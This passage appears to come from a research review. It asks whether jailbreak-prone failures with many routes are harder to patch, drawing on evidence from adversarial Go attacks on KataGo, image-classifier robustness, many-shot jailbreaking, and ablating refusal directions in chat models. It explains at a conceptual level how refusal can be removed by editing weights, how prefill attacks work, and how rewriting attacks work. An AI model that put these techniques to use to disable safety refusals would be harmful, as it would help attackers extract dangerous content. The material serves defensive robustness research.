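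These figures show that switching to a closely related route often takes little effort. They are much weaker evidence about switching to an unrelated one, which attackers may have been trying to avoid. If they were, fixing the root cause would remove the easy options, and the number of variants would matter little.

Attackers targeting language models can automate much of the switching by having a second model revise each prompt based on the target's last reply, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes.

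Switching to another route can still take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems, and a route took seven hours to find on the harder one. An attacker who has just lost that route may not want to look for another.

The number of routes could still matter in such a system, because the attacker needs only the quickest one. Suppose the time needed to find each route is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from zero to ten hours. The quickest of three routes will take two and a half hours on average, while the quickest of twelve will take about 46 minutes. Wang and colleagues add that carrying out one exploit can make another easier, because the attacker keeps the tools and experience. But if all twelve routes depend on the same difficult step, they will all be slow, and adding more will save the attacker very little time.

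### Do new routes keep appearing?

The OpenBSD record suggests that flaws in well-maintained software can run out, though slowly. The best reason to doubt that this holds for language models is that patches may create new routes. Software flaws can also return after being patched, and Stone describes some in WebKit and Windows that became exploitable again after developers had fixed them.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects in 32 language models that had received a defence against one kind of risk. They made 166 comparisons with the original models on other kinds of risk, and 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. In four cases they also gave the original model a similar amount of harmless training, which did not reproduce the increase in risk, so the defences seem to be responsible, at least in those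 cases. Some of the side effects did not appear with direct questions, only with stronger attacks.

This is weaker evidence for an endless supply of routes than it may seem, because many of the side effects were separate failures, such as leaking private data or agreeing with stereotypes. If a patch against malware requests makes a model leak email addresses, it hasn't given anyone a new way to get malware. To support the premise, researchers would have to find attacks that produce the original failure on the patched model but did not work before the patch.

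### A network that adjusts

Calculating a minimum cut in advance assumes that closing one point doesn't change the others, which may not be true of a neural network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models and across the full range of pretraining text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

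If a model compensates for a patch in this way, a failure could return by a path that looked unimportant before the patch, and the minimum cut calculated from the unpatched model would be too small. But self-repair could also help the defender, because when a jailbreak suppresses one part of the refusal mechanism, other parts may make up for some of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a more orderly explanation. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true, a task in which one or two neurons carry just over half of the signal. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 in the normal model, through 0 when it is absent, to −1 when it is reversed. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

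E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal model and 1 when the signal is absent. The contribution rises because removing the signal also removes the component's negative response to it, which was already present in the normal model. This rise can look like a repair of the damage. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

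If refusal works similarly, a graph of open and closed points is too simple, but researchers might still be able to predict how a model will adjust by measuring the strength of its connections before patching it. Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal, and their straight line fails when the signal is pushed beyond full reversal. A patch that retrains the model is even harder to represent because it can change many points and connections at once.

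### How to test the premises

Refuting a premise would not refute the claim, because failures with more routes might still be harder to patch for some other reason. For instance, safety training that barely covers a subject could leave many routes open and also make each one hard to close. Testing the premises separately is still worthwhile because it would show where the argument fails, if it does.

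| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The routes are distinct | Failures rank in much the same order whether testers count by wording, tactic or mechanism | The order changes with the method of counting |
| Closing one leaves the rest open | After a narrow patch against one attack, the others work as often as before | The others become much less successful too |
| Each fix closes only one route | Even the broadest available fix leaves other tactics working, unless it causes much more over-refusal | One fix stops tactics that developers did not use to make it, with little extra over-refusal |
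| Attackers can switch cheaply | After each patch, finding another working attack takes no longer than before | The time or cost rises steeply with each patch |
| New routes do not run out | Equally thorough searches keep finding as many new kinds of attack after each patch | New kinds become rare, although attackers are still trying varied approaches |

The test for new routes takes many rounds of attack and repair, which researchers have tried with programs that play the board game Go.

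## Adversarial training: what happens after known attacks are closed

In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, train the model to behave correctly on those inputs, and repeat the process on the retrained model. When each repair is followed by another successful attack, people call the pattern whack-a-mole.

As a formula, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

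average over inputs x of [ max over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ].

Here δ is a change that the attacker may make to the input, and the loss L measures how badly the model does on the changed input. The maximum stands for the attacker's search for the worst change. Training can therefore fall short if a real attacker uses a kind of change that the researchers never searched, or if the researchers' search misses the worst change of a kind they did search.

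### Repairing a Go program

Go should be an easy case for adversarial training, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits make it play better.

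In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 new test games.

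Another adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness, involving cyclic groups. A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. The adversary lets KataGo build the loop, then surrounds it from the outside. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the weak group inside the loop, as a human amateur would. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the whole loop.

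This adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when each move can take over an hour. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The patched program never lost to the original adversary. But after the researchers fine-tuned that adversary against the patched program, it won 92% of games, and the fine-tuning took only 8% as much computing power as the defence. The fine-tuned adversary still relied on a cyclic group, with slight changes.

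The table follows the repairs to KataGo in order.

| Repair | Effect on the attacks behind it | What a new search found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Passing attack won 0 of 1,000 games | Cyclic attack, winning 96% |
| Training on cyclic positions, from December 2022 | Original cyclic attack fell to 0% | Cyclic variant, winning 65%, and a "gift" attack, winning 91% |
| Training on positions from both new attacks, from February 2024 | Cyclic variant fell to 3%, gift attack to 0% | Another cyclic variant, winning 75% |

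The table gives win rates at 4,096 visits for cyclic attacks and at 512 for the gift attack. More search helped KataGo, but the last attack in the table still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that attack took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 41,511 for the version of KataGo it beat, but the attackers started from an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

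### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer devoted well under 1% of training games to cyclic positions, so the program may have needed more training on them. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new defender. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

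Every defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final defender could also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. If the researchers had tested it only against those adversaries, they would have concluded that the training had worked.

They then trained a new adversary without access to the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, it found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training had stopped helping. A second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program, so nine rounds of training made KataGo much harder for a newly trained adversary to beat.

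The adversary from the training rounds did better against deep search. After a final turn of training, with no defence round after it, this adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues could not have predicted which adversaries would do well against deep search, because no adversary had trained against more than 512 visits in that final stage.

The training also made the final defender weaker in normal play. It lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it started from, with both at 4,096 visits.

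Defending against a known attack took little compute in every round. The nine defence rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This difference doesn't necessarily favour the defender, because the defence works only if somebody keeps finding new attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

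### One kind of attack, many repairs

Nearly all the reliable attacks on KataGo belonged to the cyclic class. They differed in the size of the loop, its position on the board and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, because capturing the stones inside works against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the loops it had trained on, but it did not reliably handle loops with a different interior.

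If routes are counted by tactic, the cyclic attacks are a single route, which survived about a year and a half of repairs. This is direct evidence that a failure with few routes can be very hard to patch. If attacks count as separate routes when closing one leaves another open, the cyclic attacks are many routes. But that count comes from the failed repairs, so it can't support the claim that the number of routes predicts resistance to patching.

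The passing attack was also a single tactic, but it was much easier to close, probably because the type of repair was different. The rule against early passing covered every case of the mistake, including cases nobody had seen, whereas the cyclic repairs trained KataGo on examples from which it had to generalize.

The gift attack is a second route, distinct from the cyclic attack. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The attack involves no loop, and a year of training on cyclic positions did not fix the weakness. That training apparently did not create it, because KataGo's developer found that older versions also misjudged these positions.

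Training on gift positions reduced the gift adversary's win rate from 91% to 0% over 200 games. Tseng and colleagues do not report retraining that adversary against the repaired program, so the route may still be open. The original cyclic attack's win rate also fell to 0% before rising again.

Cyclic attacks may have dominated partly because the researchers started most adversaries from one that already used a cyclic attack. Two adversaries started from an early version that had not yet learned it. One of these found the gift attack, and the other learned a cyclic attack independently. Starting more adversaries from that early version might have turned up other classes of attack.

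### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method would fail on large loops. If so, replacing the convolutional network should remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it played at the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits. An adversary fine-tuned against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

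*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a hybrid of the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to a set of cyclic positions. They now suspect that the vulnerability comes from the training process, in which a program plays only against itself and may never meet an opponent that builds such positions on purpose.

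The weakness seems to have a specific location inside KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed loop and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few components differed sharply at layer 26. Adversarial training changed the same components in a similar way. These components look like a shared bottleneck, and the result suggests that ordinary training can change a bottleneck without fixing the weakness.

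### When one repair undoes another

Researchers working on image classifiers had earlier faced the problem that closing one attack can leave others open. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by adding faint noise to it or rotating it slightly. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one model could resist several such attacks at once.

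They proved that in some simple problems it cannot. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two labels using one strong clue, which is +1 or −1 and usually right, and 10,000 weak clues, each of which leans towards the right label by 0.02 on average. One attacker can shift every clue by 0.04, and another can change a single clue by 2.

If the classifier relies on the strong clue, the first attacker can't do much, but the second can turn +1 into −1. If it adds up the weak clues instead, their total averages 200 in favour of the right label. The second attacker can then change one clue by 2, which makes almost no difference, but the first can shift all of them by 0.04, which moves the total by 400, to −200. Tramèr and Boneh show that in this kind of problem no classifier can do better than a coin toss on average across the two attacks, because resisting one requires relying on the clues that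 the other can change.

The conflict is milder in real images. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and let an attacker choose between noise and rotation for each picture. A model trained only on noise classified 8.7% of the pictures correctly, and a model trained only on rotation got none right. A model trained on both got 65.7%. In most of the experiments, models trained to resist several attacks had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models that specialised in one.

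Training on noise and rotation attacks separately did not fully protect against a mixture. When the attacker applied a little of each to the same picture, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on handwritten digits it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combined jailbreaks pose a similar problem for language models.

Repairing a model is harder when the developer learns of attacks one at a time, because each new repair can undo the last. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model against one attack and then fine-tuned it on three more in turn. The table shows the percentage of images the model classified correctly under each attack when each round of training used only the newest one.

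| Newest attack in training | Noise limited in total | Spatial distortion | Noise limited per pixel | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise limited in total | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Spatial distortion | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Noise limited per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

Each repair worked against the attack it targeted, but after three repairs, an attacker who could pick the best method for each picture succeeded almost as often as at the start. Training on one kind of noise restored resistance to the other kind, but resistance to spatial distortion collapsed. The number of attacks therefore matters less than which repairs undo others.

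Dai and colleagues avoided most of the damage by keeping the old attacks in the training data and training on whichever worked best against each picture. This raised accuracy under the worst of the four attacks from 2.5% to 36.0%. In another method, they added a penalty for letting an attack move the model's output scores far from their normal values, which helped even before the later attacks appeared. A model trained this way on a single kind of noise reached 48.2% accuracy under spatial distortion, which it had not been trained on, compared with 2.1% without the penalty.

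Forgetting cannot explain the failure in Go, however. Tseng and colleagues kept the games from earlier rounds in the defenders' training data, and the defenders continued to beat the earlier adversaries but lost to new attacks.

### Training language models against attacks they have not seen

Adversarial training is awkward for language models because text changes in jumps. An attacker can't make a word slightly more harmful, so finding an effective string means trying a great many substitutions. In 2024, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided this by attacking the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before its first layer. These can change by any small amount, even if the result corresponds to no real text. (Other researchers perturb activations deeper in the model.)

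At each step, the method finds a small change to the embeddings that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that change. One version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The process took about 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched for text.

The training used no written jailbreaks, so the researchers could test whether its protection carried over to them. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the training cut the success rate of machine-generated suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5%, and cut the success rate of a method that evolves readable jailbreaks from 65% to 0%. For attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

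On Phi-3-mini, the same training left the rewriting attack's success rate unchanged at 40%. But a second version, which also kept the model close to its original behaviour, brought all three attacks to 0%. With only 40 test requests, a true rate of up to about 7% is still compatible with 0% observed. Fine-tuning without the embedding attacks gave no protection in a test on another model, so the protection seems to come from training on those attacks.

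Xhonneux and colleagues also found that refusal could depend on a request's grammar. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and some trained models refused harmless commands yet answered harmful requests phrased as polite questions. As with KataGo's trouble with loops, training had tied the right behaviour to a feature of the examples that should not have mattered.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, training on combinations of attack skills also reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks. The stronger results for language models therefore show that one fix can close more than one route. However, adaptive attacks broke all three defences of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so these results do not show that the models can withstand a determined attacker.

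### Raising the price of a long prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant keeps complying with forbidden requests, then adds the real request at the end. Each fake exchange is called a shot. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), a study led by Anthropic, found that on some tasks five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

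The attack becomes more effective in a regular way. If P is the probability of the harmful answer after n shots, then on average

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

A lower value means the attack is closer to succeeding. C sets how high the curve starts, α how quickly it falls, and K the level it approaches. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the starting point but did not reduce α. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot attacks did not prevent harmful responses to long enough prompts either.

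An invented example shows why α matters so much. Let K be zero, and suppose an attack succeeds once the value falls to 1. With C at 10 and α at 0.5, the attack takes 100 shots. Doubling C raises this to 400, which only inconveniences the attacker. Halving α instead raises it to 10,000, and reducing α to zero would stop the attack at any length.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in proper behaviour. On three of four test sets, additional shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, they still did, but less than before. Jailbreaks with 48 shots, close to the most the model could read, almost stopped working, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before the training.

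The two results may not conflict. Ackerman and Panickssery worked with one small model that accepted about 8,000 tokens, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts of nearly 70,000. On the fourth test set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 shots, roughly four times as much text as their model accepts. The repair closes the route on that model, but on a model that accepts whole books, a similar repair might only force attackers to use longer prompts.

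Changing the prompt can also work, without retraining. Schaeffer, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study, writes that modifying the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports large reductions from adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. It describes the attack as a gradual drift of the model's internal state away from a region associated with refusal. The number of possible fake conversations is practically unlimited, yet one added example counteracts many of them, presumably because they all push the model in a similar direction.

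### Attackers and defenders that train together

Some researchers have recently trained an attacking model and a defending model together, as in the Go experiments. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares a model trained this way with the original model and with one trained using a rival method, Self-RedTeam. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | Rewriting attack (PAIR) | Rewriting attack (TAP) | Machine-generated text (GCG) | Attacker from the joint training |
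|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Joint training | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

These results are strong because the first three attacks adapt to the model under test. Joint training was most effective against readable prompts, which were its main target. It also more than halved the success of machine-generated text, although Self-RedTeam did slightly better against such text.

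But the attacker in the last column had taken part in the defender's training. KataGo's final defender also did well against every adversary from its own training, yet it failed against a new one that Tseng and colleagues trained. A closer equivalent of the Go test would be to train a new attacker, with a large budget, against the finished model.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, uses this kind of renewed search as its standard test, optimising attacks against whatever defence is in place. If developers train a detector on those attacks, the benchmark can run the same search against the new detector, so the attacker can always respond to the latest defence. The defences that held up best in its tests restrict where an AI agent may get the values it passes to its tools, such as the recipient of an email. Like the rule against early passing in Go, these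 restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack, so they apply however the attacker words the request.

### Which premises survive

The premise that each fix closes only one route has the least support. Training on embeddings weakened several kinds of written jailbreak, and a penalty on output scores protected image classifiers from unseen distortions. In Go, one rule ended the passing attack. Narrow fixes are common, but a large number of routes doesn't force developers to use them.

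Only some pairs of attacks are independent. Training on cyclic positions left the gift attack open, while training against one kind of image noise helped against another. Results on noise and spatial distortion suggest that closing one route can widen another, a possibility the original argument leaves out. Where this happens, having even two routes could make a failure harder to patch.

The Go results fairly strongly support the premise that attackers can switch with little computing power, at least to a close variant. Fine-tuning an existing adversary took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it defeated. Switching was much harder for adversaries trained from scratch against a program that used a lot of search. The many-shot results also show that a repair can greatly increase the effort an attack requires without closing any exploit route.

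Whether new routes run out depends on what researchers count. Over nine rounds, they kept finding new cyclic variants with no sign of running out, but all the work on KataGo has found only three classes of attack. Nine rounds with a handful of adversaries are too few to show that either the variants or the classes are endless.

None of these studies compares many failures with different numbers of routes, so none tests the claim directly. But the Go results show that counting by tactic can badly underestimate resistance, because a single tactic still worked after every attempt to train it away. Resistance there seems to have depended on whether the repair captured the feature that all the variants shared.

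## Refusal ablation: how many internal directions carry refusal

KataGo kept losing to cyclic attacks because the repairs never fixed the weakness those attacks shared. In chat models, the best-studied candidate for such a shared weakness is the refusal direction. Protecting it would be enough only if refusal didn't also depend on other directions. Researchers have tried to count these directions mainly by ablation, in which they remove a direction from the model's activations and check whether the model still refuses.

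### Finding a direction and removing it

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by the difference-in-means method, subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. If r̂ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, directional ablation replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ · x is the component of x along r̂.

Suppose r̂ is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). A request with activation (5, 2, 4) has a component of 6 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 6r̂, or (4, 4, 2), and leaves (1, −2, 2), whose component along r̂ is zero.

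Ablating r̂ leaves every component of the activation perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. For example, the direction s = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) is perpendicular to r̂, and the activation's component along s is 3 before and after the ablation. If s represents the topic of the request, the model can still produce an answer on that topic. If s also carries refusal, the model may continue to refuse, which is why ablation can help count the directions that carry refusal.

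In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, they computed candidate directions at several token positions in every layer, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. Before ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With that one direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

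These tests show that removing one direction can disable refusal and that adding it can cause refusal, but not that the model has only one such direction. If refusal needed ten directions at once, removing any one of them would disable it, so finding one whose removal works doesn't reveal how many there are.

Even in these older models, one direction did not always account for all refusal. Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, and tested the edited models on 159 other harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of them without a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation), but to only 4.4% with its usual one. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. Further analysis suggested that the wording of Llama's system prompt could not fully explain the gap, so the Llama models apparently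 had another source of refusal that the edit did not remove.

### Why refusal might be so concentrated

Refusals in training data often open with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain why a single direction can affect refusal so strongly. When every refusal begins with the same token, each training example pushes the activations towards making that token more likely, so the examples tend to push in the same direction.

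Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank, which is the total squared size of the vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. A stable rank of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line. For the vectors that record which token each training refusal starts with, the formula reduces to

stable rank = 1 ÷ (share of refusals with the most common first token).

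The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts the same way, 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if four openings are equally common.

In experiments on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, more varied refusal openings could raise the stable rank of the activation changes and make refusal harder to remove with a single direction. One small model is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, a low number of refusal directions partly reflects how developers phrase refusals, not only how a model represents harm.

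### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by training them. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any vector whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests.

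They then looked for whole regions in which every direction had these effects. Each region is a cone, made up of all the vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. With two b's, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Negative values of λ are excluded because they could make the b's work against each other.

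The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But in cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so counting the ones that work is meaningless without a rule for when two of them are distinct.

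Perpendicularity is not a sufficient test, because removing one direction can still change the component along the other in a later layer. In the numerical example, removing r̂ left the s component unchanged at 3 in that layer. Suppose the next layer adds half of the r̂ component to the s component. Normally, the s component would rise from 3 to 6. After the ablation there is nothing to add, so it stays at 3, half its normal value.

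Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. The two ablations might therefore disrupt the same mechanism in different ways.

They proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Directions a and b are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

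cos(x_l, a) = cos(x_l with b ablated, a), and
cos(x_l, b) = cos(x_l with a ablated, b).

Here x_l is the activation at layer l, and cos is cosine similarity, the component along a direction divided by the length of the activation. The ablation applies to earlier layers too, so the test also detects indirect effects. In practice, the researchers trained each new direction to make these differences small at the last token of harmful requests.

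They found several such directions, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Ablating a later direction generally worked less often than ablating an earlier one, but still much more often than ablating a random vector. The decline could mean that models have only a few independent refusal directions, or that the search gets harder with every added constraint. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

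Removing the directions together gives better evidence that they are distinct. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional independent direction raised the attack success rate. After four removals, the rate exceeded that for the difference-in-means direction, and the gains then shrank. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. But the researchers trained all the independent directions on the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. That may have made the search less likely to find a completely separate mechanism.

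### Different reasons for refusing

Models may also refuse requests that are not dangerous, such as a request to describe their childhood, which they never had, or a question that is missing essential information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, unsupported tasks and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

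The directions were clearly different. A typical pair had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the strength of the added direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its replies. A direction from questions that assumed the model had a human life made it stress that it was not human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

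This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism at the high strengths used in the main comparison. With Gemma-2-9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Directions that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike in such a test, even if they work through different mechanisms.

Ablation separated the directions better. Joad and colleagues removed each one in turn and measured how many requests the model stopped refusing. They also tested one mixed direction, computed from requests in all 11 categories.

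| Model | Best of the 11 separate directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the table supports the idea that different refusals share a large component. Mixing may help so much because averaging cancels most of what is specific to each category. Suppose half of each direction's squared length is shared and half is specific to its category. Any two of the 11 directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what the researchers measured. Removing one direction would leave half of the shared signal, while removing the average of all 11 would leave only about 8%.

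The results for the separate directions are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues report that removing a general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. But removing that direction from Gemma ended only 1.8% of refusals in the combined test, which seems far too low if safety refusals collapsed and were a reasonable share of that test. All three models have seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

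More recent work supports a distinction between safety refusals and other kinds. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour, beyond which control should stop improving. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Three extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well.

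The researchers also instructed the models to refuse every request, even one to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Five directions were not enough to control this kind of refusal reliably. On the Qwen model, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent, so the failure to control refusal there may partly reflect damage to the model.

### One direction against five

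In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested whether one direction is still enough in models that reason at length before answering. The method trains a classifier to separate activations for harmful and harmless requests, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger removed one, three or five of these directions and measured how often the model gave harmful information when asked without a jailbreak.

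| Model | Unedited | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (no reasoning) | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction greatly reduced refusal in the smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, removing five directions instead of one raised the success rate from 20% to 73%, but in Qwen3-14B, removing even five had little effect. Removing up to ten random directions did not reduce refusal in either of these larger models, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the increase in Qwen3-8B.

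Winninger concludes that larger reasoning models spread refusal over several dimensions. This may be right, but the number of directions needed also depends on how they are chosen. On Qwen3-8B, five directions chosen by two other methods gave success rates of only 34% and 37%. Winninger also selected layers by how well the classifier worked there, not by whether ablation worked, so the weak results on the largest model could come from choosing the wrong layers.

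Leaving the first of the five directions in place made the ablation much less effective. When Winninger added the directions to activations for harmless requests, the first caused refusals, the second caused some but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and the others did almost nothing. The later directions may help sustain a refusal without being able to start one.

Winninger considers measurement the study's most serious problem, because changing the automated judge's instructions can change the scores. People also struggle to judge some answers, such as one that explains how to make a bomb but uses soap as the main ingredient.

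The directions that carry refusal can be counted in two ways, with opposite implications for safety. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that can each disable refusal when removed alone, so a higher count gives an attacker more choices. Winninger counted directions that an attacker has to remove together, so a higher count makes the attacker's job harder. A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone could therefore be easier to break than a model with a single direction.

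### Reading the decision and changing it

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried to separate the two using a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A strong prefill made Qwen2.5-1.5B comply with nearly every harmful request, so Kwon used a weaker one. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. Since all 70 were harmful and had the same prefill, a difference in activations between the two groups should reflect the decision to refuse more closely than a difference between harmful and harmless requests does.

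Kwon scored each candidate direction by the chance that it would rank a random refused request above a random accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best difference-in-means direction from a search of all the layers and several token positions scored about 0.73. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the whole activation, scored about 0.85. Kwon infers that the decision is spread over several directions.

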